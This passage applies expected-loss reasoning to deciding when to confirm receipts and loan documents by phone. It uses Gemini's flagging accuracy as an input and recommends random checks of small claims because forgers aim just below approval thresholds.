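Suppose confirming a document by phone costs £10 in staff time and 1% of documents are false. For a £40 dinner receipt, the expected loss is only 40p. If Gemini flags the receipt and is as accurate as it was in the receipt study, the chance that the receipt is false rises to 26% and the expected loss to £10.40, just enough to justify a call.

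For a £20,000 loan, the expected loss is £200 before any check. If a check as accurate as Gemini's finds nothing wrong, the chance that the document is false falls to about 0.2%, which still leaves an expected loss of £40. The lender should therefore contact the issuer or get the data directly, even when the paperwork looks perfect. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend authenticated source records and confirmation through an independent channel for decisions with serious consequences.

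Forgers can use a fixed threshold to work out how much they can safely claim, and Pay lists amounts just below an approval limit among the established warning signs. The organisation should therefore also confirm a random sample of small claims.
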